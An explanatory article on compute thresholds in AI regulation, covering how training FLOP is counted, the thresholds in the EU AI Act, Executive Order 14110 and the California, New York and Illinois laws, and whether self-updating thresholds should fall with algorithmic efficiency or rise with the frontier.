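# Self-updating compute thresholds for AI regulation

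## What a compute threshold does and why a fixed number stops fitting

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. President Biden set a threshold in a 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, and legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written thresholds into law. Each of these numbers is fixed, while the amount of compute developers use, and what they get from it, changes every year. A self-updating threshold would change too, either by a formula or by the decision of an agency with the power to revise it.

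### How training compute is counted

A model covered by these laws is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts step by step while running data through the model. Each adjustment takes many small calculations, which are counted in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers advertise a different quantity, FLOP per second, which measures speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that comparison FLOP per second is the car's speed.

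Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, present two ways of arriving at the total. The parameter-based method starts from the model. Developers cut their training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the data passes through the model, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so

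training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly more than the EU's threshold. The formula works best for simple designs. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the developer has to count only those.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that top speed they reached in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At top speed for a week, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At a more realistic utilisation of, say, 40 per cent, 10,000 of these chips would need about thirteen weeks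 to reach 10^25 FLOP. Because the two methods draw on different records, an inspector can check one result against the other.

Neither method is exact, and neither is standard. Heim and Koessler think this matters little while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. Their view is reasonable for a developer far above the threshold, but less so for one just under it.

It is harder to decide which operations to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of general data, then improve it through fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (in which the model's outputs earn rewards). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because the later stages usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew, and because many firms fine-tune the same model, which would make measuring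 again each time impractical. Legislators chose to count more than pre-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and the American state laws add reinforcement learning and other "material modifications".

Developments since 2024 favour the wider count. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, which recommends including by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters. It also warns that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Models such as OpenAI's o1 get part of their ability from computation done while they answer a question, which no measure of training compute includes.

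### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can impose a legal duty before anyone has used the model. Developers have to plan large training runs and secure the chips for them, so they can estimate the compute before training starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates and tests of what a model can do track danger more closely than compute does. Those measures are much harder to obtain, though, and nobody can test a model before it exists.

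Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud provider knows roughly how much compute its customer used and can confirm it without seeing the model's design. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

The last reason is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes in predicting data. Models trained with more compute, data and parameters make fewer errors, and fewer errors tend to go with greater ability. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills improve much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.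 Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests score answers. Either way, a FLOP count gives a developer or regulator only a rough idea of what a model will be able to do.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler, like the law-journal article, treat the threshold as a filter. Crossing it should alert the regulator to a model and oblige the developer to investigate, and the results should determine what precautions the developer must take.

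### The thresholds in law

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The American instruments attach duties directly to the number. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, where smaller models might already help someone make a weapon. The three state laws all use 10^26 and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

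| Instrument | Threshold | Legal effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110, general models | 10^26 operations | Developer had to report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
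| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^23 operations | Same reporting duties | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency report for new models; above $500 million revenue, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency report and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a published safety framework | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
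| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency report and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a safety framework and a yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The state entries come from Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill to amend the RAISE Act printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois dates come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and the EU fining date comes from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Tam reported in *United States* that Congress had several bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules before it but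 had passed none by late November 2026. So in December 2026, only the EU and California thresholds impose duties on anyone.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The three states share a threshold, so an error in it affects all of them. The report still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

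### How a fixed number drifts

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in a year when only the largest training run reaches it. Three developments then begin to change what the threshold means.

Algorithmic progress lets developers build more capable models below a fixed threshold, because better designs, training methods and uses of data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an older estimate that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP three years later using a sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both the European and American thresholds, so no duty would apply to the new model even though the legislature meant to cover models of that capability.

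The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. After three years at that rate, the largest run uses 64 times as much compute as the first run to reach a fixed threshold, so the threshold is less than 2 per cent of the largest run's compute. Developers with smaller runs cross it too. If everyone's runs grow at the same pace, a company whose biggest run is a tenth the size of the leader's reaches the threshold about twenty months after the leader. The largest runs would also take about twenty months to grow from the EU's threshold of 10^25 to the American threshold of 10^26.

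The falling price of hardware changes who those developers are. Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, gives a rough sense of the pace. If the price of an operation halves at the same rate, a run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. The model will be no more capable, but many more organisations will be able to pay for it, and the threshold will start to cover smaller ones. Falling hardware prices also contribute to compute growth, since a fixed budget buys a bigger run each year, but the two are distinct. Compute growth can come entirely from a few rich companies spending more, in which case the number of models above the threshold rises and the number of developers may hardly change.

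The $500 million revenue test in the state laws partly addresses this problem. A small company that crosses 10^26 because chips have become cheap must publish a transparency report but is exempt from the heaviest duties. The test doesn't help with algorithmic progress, because the laws don't cover a company whose model stays under 10^26, however high its revenue.

There is already some sign of drift in both directions. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26, with other major laboratories likely to follow soon. It also noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall below the line, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. This example shows that risky models exist below 10^26, but not that algorithmic progress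 has put frontier capability there, because how easily a model can be hijacked depends on how well its developer has secured it, and a model of any size can be insecure.

Legislators knew about the problem. When California considered SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, critics objected that a threshold nobody could update would eventually catch routine models and miss efficient, dangerous ones, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of state bills. In SB 53, the legislature kept the fixed number but told the California Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, presents that duty as a response to "scope creep", the steady growth in the number of covered developers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by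 staying narrow* puts more emphasis on the opposite failure, that a static threshold will miss equally powerful models that took less compute to train.

These two worries call for opposite corrections, because the threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capability but rise to keep covering the same few companies. Heim and Koessler list reasons for each change and conclude that the right direction is not obvious.

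### What a self-updating threshold needs

Whichever way the number moves, any design for moving it has to settle four matters.

A self-updating threshold needs a reference quantity, something measurable that it follows, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, the size of the largest training run or the number of models above the threshold. Choosing this quantity is a policy decision, even when it looks technical, because it determines what the law holds constant. Someone also has to be able to observe the quantity, which is hard when developers keep their training details secret, and a company should not be able to shift it to its own advantage.

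A self-updating threshold needs a rule that turns a change in the reference quantity into a change in the threshold. The rule can be anything from a scheduled formula, such as "divide the threshold by last year's measured algorithmic progress every January", to a broad standard. The EU AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to amend its thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", but doesn't specify how to tell when an amendment is necessary. A formula lets a developer calculate the threshold for a run planned for next year, provided it can predict the statistic the formula uses, while a standard lets the regulator respond to developments the formula's designers didn't anticipate.

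In the EU, the Commission decides whether to change the threshold. In California, the department only recommends changes, and the legislature must pass a new law to make them. Even if a formula updates the threshold, a person or body must publish the official figure each year and choose between rival estimates of it. A developer who thinks the figure is wrong also needs to know whom to challenge.

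Finally, the design needs safeguards against errors, because an error in the rate compounds. Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every sixteen months. Over three years, a schedule based on that estimate would lower a threshold about fivefold, while one based on the nine-month estimate would lower it sixteenfold. If the sixteen-month figure is right, the faster schedule would cover models less than a third as demanding to train as those the legislature had in mind. A floor on the threshold, or a limit on how far it can move in a year, would contain such an error. A power to reclassify individual models would handle single cases that the threshold gets wrong. The EU already has this power for models below its threshold of 10^25, where the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold.

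## Should the threshold fall with efficiency or rise with the frontier?

The right direction depends on what legislators want the threshold to do. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger (the constant-capability purpose), it must fall, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach that level with less compute each year. If they want regulators to examine the newest and strongest models, whose abilities nobody has seen before (the frontier-tracking purpose), it must rise with the largest training runs. Otherwise regulators will spend more and more of their time on models that experts already understand.

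When legislators set a threshold, one number can cover both the models they fear and the newest models, because these are the same models. Over time, the two groups diverge. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, at and below the frontier, which they put at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 2024. President Biden's executive order used 10^26 and so covered only models larger than any that existed, while the EU's 10^25 covered the largest existing ones. By the time California wrote 10^26 into SB 53 in 2025, a few existing models had probably passed it. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would use the same figure again, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

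The EU's AI Act reflects both purposes. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, since legislators who meant a fixed date would have named it for legal certainty. On their reading, the Commission has to move the threshold with the frontier. But Article 51 also tells the Commission to consider "algorithmic improvements", which are most naturally a reason to lower the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. The 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends raising the threshold.

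### The EU's number after three years

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that since then the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 each year, while the compute of the largest runs has grown 4.5-fold a year. A regulator would have to divide the threshold by 3 every year to hold capability constant, but multiply it by 4.5 to keep pace with the frontier.

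| Threshold in FLOP | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant capability (divide by 3 a year) | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Frontier tracking (multiply by 4.5 a year) | 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| Ratio between the two | 1 | 13.5 | about 180 | about 2,500 |

The 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in the earlier example would need about thirteen weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. In the same time, about 370 chips would reach the lower threshold for December 2026, and about 910,000 would reach the higher one.

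On these assumptions, the actual threshold of 10^25 FLOP now suits neither purpose. A model trained with that much compute in December 2026 is as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. Regulators who care about the 2023 level of capability therefore miss every model between 3.7 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Those who care about the frontier have to deal with many models far behind the leaders, because 10^25 is barely 1 per cent of the frontier-tracking figure.

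Other growth rates narrow the gap but don't close it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that the compute used for large models was doubling every seven months and algorithmic efficiency every eight to nine. Over three years, those rates would give a falling threshold of about 5 × 10^23 and a rising one of about 3.5 × 10^26, roughly 660 times apart. Even if efficiency doubles only every sixteen months, as Reason Foundation estimates, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the two thresholds would be about 300 times apart after three years.

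### What else should move the number

Legislators ultimately care about harm, which depends on more than capability. So Heim and Koessler also consider developments other than efficiency that should raise or lower a threshold.

Heim and Koessler's first reason for expecting a precautionary threshold to rise is that regulators will understand the risks better. Regulators impose duties on large models because the models might be dangerous and nobody yet knows. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, regulators can stop covering them. Whether the threshold should then rise depends on where it started. The argument fits the EU's threshold, which covered existing models as a precaution. It fits the executive order's 10^26 less well, because a regulator who sets a threshold above every existing model assumes those models are safe enough, and testing may prove that assumption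 wrong.

The balance between offence and defence also matters. The same model can help a criminal find flaws in a company's software and help the company fix them, and Heim and Koessler leave open which side will gain more. They also point to the threat landscape, meaning how many people want to misuse AI and how capable they are of doing so, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Societal adaptation is the ability of institutions and the public to manage the risks of a given model capability, and it may improve over time. For example, a bank that no longer relies on voice to identify callers loses less when anyone can clone a voice. If adaptation goes well, a model that justified special duties in 2023 may not justify them in 2026, and the regulator can raise the threshold without accepting more risk.

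Cheaper hardware lets more developers cross the threshold but doesn't change the risk from any one model. Heim and Koessler accept that the added cost of compliance and oversight could be a reason to raise the threshold, but they warn that doing so means accepting a higher level of risk for society. They also criticise Article 51 of the EU's law for listing "increased hardware efficiency" alongside algorithmic improvements as if the two had similar effects, which they think may reflect a misunderstanding. The article doesn't mention better knowledge of risk or societal adaptation.

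They therefore claim that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. Lowering the threshold at the full rate of algorithmic progress keeps the capability of models at the threshold constant, but it keeps risk constant only if that capability stays equally dangerous. If society is learning to cope with that capability, the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

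A simple formula shows how much adaptation each outcome would take. Let *a* be the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. Let *s* be the yearly factor by which society's tolerance grows, so that if *s* is 2, society can cope each year with models that would have needed twice as much compute at the starting date. To hold risk constant, a regulator multiplies the threshold each year by

*s* ÷ *a*.

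If algorithmic progress is threefold a year and there is no adaptation (*s* = 1), the threshold falls by two thirds a year. If *s* is 2, it falls by one third a year, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP becomes about 3 × 10^24 after three years. If *s* is 3, adaptation cancels out algorithmic progress and the threshold stays the same. For the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, which grow 4.5-fold a year, *s* would have to be 13.5. There is no agreed way to measure *s*, but under this formula adaptation justifies a slower fall much more easily than it justifies tracking the frontier.

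The formula also shows that the upper limit holds only if *s* never drops below 1. Heim and Koessler say that malicious actors may become more numerous and that AI may help attackers more than defenders. In either case, a threshold would have to fall faster than algorithmic progress to hold risk constant. Improvements after training could have a similar effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that methods such as fine-tuning can add as much capability as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. If those methods keep improving, models of a given size will become more dangerous in ways that a measure of training efficiency might not capture. Heim and Koessler expect the gains to be limited and suggest that regulators could allow a roughly tenfold margin. The upper limit is a sensible default, but regulators may need to lower thresholds faster than it allows.

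### The regulatory dilemma

Suppose a new training method halves the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability. A regulator who wants to keep covering that capability should halve the threshold. But more startups and academic groups can now reach the capability too. The duties are a heavier burden for them, and the regulator has more organisations to supervise, which are both reasons to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma, because the same gain in efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold and a reason to raise it.

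A better algorithm doesn't by itself push anyone over a fixed threshold, since 10^25 operations cost the same however well a developer uses them. Small developers come into scope when the regulator lowers the threshold to keep covering the same capability, or when hardware gets cheaper. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), a working paper by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and gives the example of an image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

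Winter and Bullock write more broadly about legal rules that rely on a measurable proxy for what lawmakers care about, as a speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. A rule is overinclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive if it misses cases within it. They conclude that cheaper compute and better algorithms will probably make a well-designed compute threshold both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after it takes effect.

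However, whether a rule covers too much depends on its purpose. If legislators care only about danger, cheaper hardware doesn't make a compute threshold overinclusive, because a startup's model above 10^25 FLOP is no less capable than a large company's model trained with the same compute. The threshold becomes overinclusive only if legislators also want to spare small developers. The dilemma therefore comes from using one number for both purposes. A separate test for company size could serve the second purpose, as the $500 million revenue test in the American state laws does. With such a test, a legislature could lower its compute threshold without imposing the heaviest duties on startups.

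The drawback of that solution is that a small company can train a dangerous model too. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the drafters probably added this condition to reassure startups. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model. It had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is so wide that a $100 million cost test would very likely have missed the model.

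In 2024, Winter and Bullock advised legislators to state the purpose of a compute threshold in the law itself, to require frequent reviews and to let agencies update the number quickly. In 2026 they put more weight on letting an agency write and revise the definition of a frontier model, because an agency can act faster than a legislature. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) also support regular updates and describe numerical thresholds as particularly likely to become obsolete. Fast updates are valuable, but an agency with no stated purpose for its threshold would still face the same choice as the European Commission about whether to raise or lower it. The 2024 advice to state the purpose in law is more useful for making that choice.

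### The case for lowering the number

A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after stronger models have appeared, because an attacker only needs one that is good enough. This is the main reason to hold capability constant when updating the threshold. It becomes more urgent as costs fall and more developers can reach a given performance, an increase that Pilz, Heim and Brown call the "access effect" in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

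CNAS estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. Based on its estimated rate of algorithmic progress, better algorithms cut the cost roughly 130-fold and cheaper hardware cuts it another seven- or eightfold. It also expected developers without access to the newest chips to match the leaders' models two to three years later. A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt models with a dangerous capability while many more developers were becoming able to train them.

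The most obvious objection to a falling threshold is the regulatory burden. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but over 200 had by mid-2024. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 in December 2026 would cover a large share of those and many newer ones. The burden also grows with time. In the 370-chip example, after three more years of threefold annual progress, anyone with fourteen chips could reach the threshold. No regulator could supervise every group that owns fourteen chips, so a falling threshold can delay the spread of a capability but will eventually stop working.

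A falling threshold also holds constant whatever level of capability the legislature first chose, even if that level was never dangerous. The EU's negotiators had little evidence that models at 10^25 FLOP could cause serious harm, and a late 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer claimed that asking GPT-4-era models about bioweapons or cyberattacks gave little more than a Google search would. If that was right, lowering the threshold every year from December 2023 would impose duties on ever smaller developers to guard against a capability that didn't warrant them. The argument for lowering the threshold is much stronger if it starts at a level where tests have found danger. Proposed treaties that would ban training above a threshold use the same reasoning to lower it over time, and for them the starting level matters even more.

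### The case for raising it

Transformer's newsletter article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also makes a good case for raising the threshold. It focuses on dangerous abilities that models don't yet have but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon, which will probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any before them. The article suggests setting the threshold between GPT-4's compute and what its successor would need, then testing every model above it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator raises the threshold and repeats the process with the next generation. Only a handful of companies ever have to comply, and startups avoid the expense.

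Falling costs support this argument as well. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that cheaper training also helps the largest investors, who use it to push the frontier forward and keep their lead. New capabilities should therefore continue to appear first in those investors' models, which is where a threshold that rises with the frontier directs attention.

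Under this procedure, the regulator raises the threshold only if the tests find nothing dangerous, whereas a threshold tied to the largest training run rises automatically. That condition is harder to meet in 2026. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's makers), many of them critical. For hacking, at least, a regulator following the article's procedure would have to stop raising the threshold at that point. The article doesn't say what should happen next. A closing note leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous capabilities reach smaller models.

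The main objection to a rising threshold is that it stops covering models that are still dangerous. If CNAS's estimate of a two- to three-year lag holds, developers with older chips could train models with similar hacking abilities by 2028 or 2029. By then, a threshold that grew 4.5-fold a year would be 20 to 90 times higher than in 2026, and these models would fall far below it.

One reply is that society will have adapted in the meantime. This is plausible for software, because its owners can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Testing at the frontier helps defenders learn what to prepare for. Adaptation is less plausible for biological weapons, because defences such as new vaccines and better disease surveillance take longer to build. Heim and Koessler say that a threshold below the frontier could be warranted if society fails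 to keep pace.

The adaptation would also have to cover much more than copies of old models. In the three-year example, a developer in December 2026 could train a model with just under 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP without crossing the frontier-tracking threshold. Training an equally capable model with 2023 methods would have taken about 2,500 times the EU's original threshold. Anyone who uses adaptation to defend the higher threshold must therefore believe that society has learned to cope with models that strong.

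Another reply is that other rules can cover the models a rising threshold leaves out. Heim and Koessler think most AI requirements shouldn't depend on training compute, and criminal and liability laws apply to misuse of a model of any size. But those laws mostly operate after harm has occurred, whereas the duties attached to a compute threshold are meant to prevent it. The reply is strongest in the EU, where providers of smaller general-purpose models still have to meet documentation and copyright rules, and the Commission can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk. The American state laws depend more on the threshold. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer whose models all fell below it would no longer have any duties under SB 53's rules for frontier models, however dangerous those models were.

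Legislators could set two thresholds instead of choosing one direction. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses laws with several thresholds that trigger different duties. A high threshold could rise with the frontier and require thorough testing, while a lower one could track a fixed level of capability and require only a light duty, such as registration. The lower threshold could also be specific to a field. The executive order's 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was an early version of this, and the article quotes a comment to the US Treasury that thresholds for biology and cybersecurity should be "more static, and capture an absolute level of risk".

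Two thresholds are harder to administer than one. A regulator would have to decide how much biological data makes a model count as biological, and checking what data a developer used is difficult. The lower threshold would also face the same limit as any falling threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that specialised models may come to need so little compute that no threshold for them is practical.

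## How a schedule of falling thresholds would work

A falling schedule is the most direct way to write into law the goal of keeping the threshold at a constant level of capability. The legislature sets a starting threshold and date, and a formula then lowers the threshold in step with algorithmic progress. Neither the EU nor the American states have adopted such a schedule, so the proposals come mainly from researchers and draft international treaties.

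### The formula

Let T0 be the starting threshold, g the yearly factor of algorithmic progress (the *a* of the earlier formula) and t the number of years since the starting date. The threshold at time t is then

T(t) = T0 / g^t.

If g is 3, a regulator starting from the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 can divide the threshold by 3 once a year, or by the square root of 3 (about 1.73) every six months. Both schedules give the same threshold each October.

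| Date | Yearly steps (FLOP) | Six-monthly steps (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to reach the six-monthly figure in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,500 |
| April 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 18,800 |
| October 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,800 |
| April 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6,300 |
| October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
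| April 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2,100 |
| October 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

The last column assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

In this version the legislature has to guess g in advance. The alternative is to use a measured figure:

T(t) = T0 / A(t).

Here A is a published index that starts at 1. If a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the starting date now takes 2 × 10^25, then A is 5 and the threshold falls to a fifth of its starting value. If progress is threefold every year, A(t) equals 3^t and the two formulas agree. But a developer can't know next year's threshold until somebody publishes that year's index.

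*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of measuring algorithmic progress: the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, and the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. The first gives A directly, while the second gives a gain in points on a capability scale, which someone would have to convert into compute before a law could use it. Researchers' estimates of the rate of progress also differ widely, so the design has to allow for an index that is sometimes wrong.

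### Design choices

The schedule's starting date has to match the date of the evidence behind its starting threshold. Suppose a legislature copies the executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP into a law that takes effect in January 2026, and starts the schedule that day. If the legislature wanted to cover the capability that 10^26 FLOP could produce in October 2023, its first threshold would be about eleven times too high, and every later threshold would be too high by the same factor.

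Long steps let developers train more capable models without crossing the threshold. In September 2024 the yearly schedule still stands at 10^26 FLOP, although a developer can by then stay below that and match a 2023 model of almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Six-monthly steps keep the gap between those two figures below a factor of 1.73. Long steps also give a developer with a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP a good reason to finish it in September, before the threshold falls in October. But with short steps, a run that lasts several months may begin while one threshold applies and end while another does, so the law has to specify which date counts. Heim and Koessler think regulators should review a threshold at least every couple of months, but a regulator could do that and still change the number only once a year.

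Publishing each threshold before it applies helps developers plan. If the regulator announces in January the threshold for training runs that start in July, a developer knows its duties before it books the chips. But the threshold would then always be based on half-year-old figures, which makes it 1.73 times too high if progress is threefold a year. The regulator could instead calculate the threshold for July, but it would then be forecasting progress again.

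Smoothing spreads the effect of a sudden jump in efficiency over several years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold on its own. If an index picked up such a jump within a year, an unsmoothed threshold would fall sevenfold at once. Suppose the law instead divides the threshold each year by the geometric average of the last three yearly factors. If the jump follows two years of threefold progress, that average is the cube root of 3 × 3 × 7.2, or about 4. If progress then returns to threefold a year, the threshold takes two more years to reflect the whole jump. Until then it is too high, by a factor of 1.8 in the first year and 1.3 in the second.

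Averaging protects less against a bad estimate than capping how far the threshold can fall in a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The geometric mean of one reading of 60 and two readings of 3 is still about 8. A cap of, for example, fivefold a year gives the regulator time to find the mistake. If the reading was right, the law has to specify whether the excess lapses or carries over into the next year. The law should also let the threshold rise again when a later revision shows that the index was too high, since otherwise every overestimate would lower the threshold permanently.

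Without a floor, the schedule would eventually reach ordinary computer users. If progress is threefold per year, a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023 falls to 10^22 in early 2032. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in about a week. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 as the lowest threshold in their draft treaty partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. A floor protects such people and limits the regulator's workload, but once the threshold reaches the floor, it stops keeping up with progress, like any other fixed threshold.

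These choices fit into one rule. Let F be the floor, c the cap and ḡ the smoothed yearly factor. Then

next threshold = the larger of F and (current threshold / the smaller of c and ḡ).

With a floor of 10^22 and a cap of 5, an erroneous reading of 60 in October 2026 would lower the next year's threshold from 3.7 × 10^24 to 7.4 × 10^23. Without smoothing or a cap, the threshold would fall to 6.2 × 10^22.

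The law could require a new calculation between scheduled steps if, for instance, a developer matches the reference capability with less than half the compute that the current threshold implies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately where waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

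### Adjusting for methods instead of dates

One response to President Biden's executive order was to adjust the number for the developer's methods. Regulators would first estimate how much compute it takes, with standard methods, to reach a capability they consider risky. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, a developer using standard methods has to report above 10^26. A developer with better methods has to report if it reaches the same capability with less. In symbols, a developer reports when

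C × e ≥ 10^26,

where C is the training compute and e is the number of times by which the developer's methods are more efficient than the standard ones. A developer with fourfold better methods would report from 2.5 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler list this product, known as effective compute, among the alternatives to a plain count of operations.

This rule is more precise than a schedule. A company that still uses 2023 methods in 2026 keeps the 2023 threshold, and a company with a secret improvement can't use it to stay out of scope. But regulators and developers would have to agree on the standard methods, predict how much compute each capability needs, and redo the work whenever a better method became common. A cloud provider can confirm a FLOP count but not e, which only the developer knows before the model exists. The developer also has a reason to understate it.

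There is also a case for not adjusting the threshold for efficiency at all, because a simple number is easier to enforce. That argument is persuasive for a reporting duty meant to track frontier models, but not for a law meant to apply at a fixed level of capability.

### Treaties that would lower a ban

Most of the existing proposals for falling thresholds concern bans. A threshold set too high in a reporting law means a missing report, but in a treaty that bans training above a certain size, it lets someone legally build what the treaty was meant to prevent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international agreements and finds that their thresholds are generally lower than those in domestic laws, with oversight beginning between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. It also reports that the thresholds are expected to be revised periodically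 as algorithms improve.

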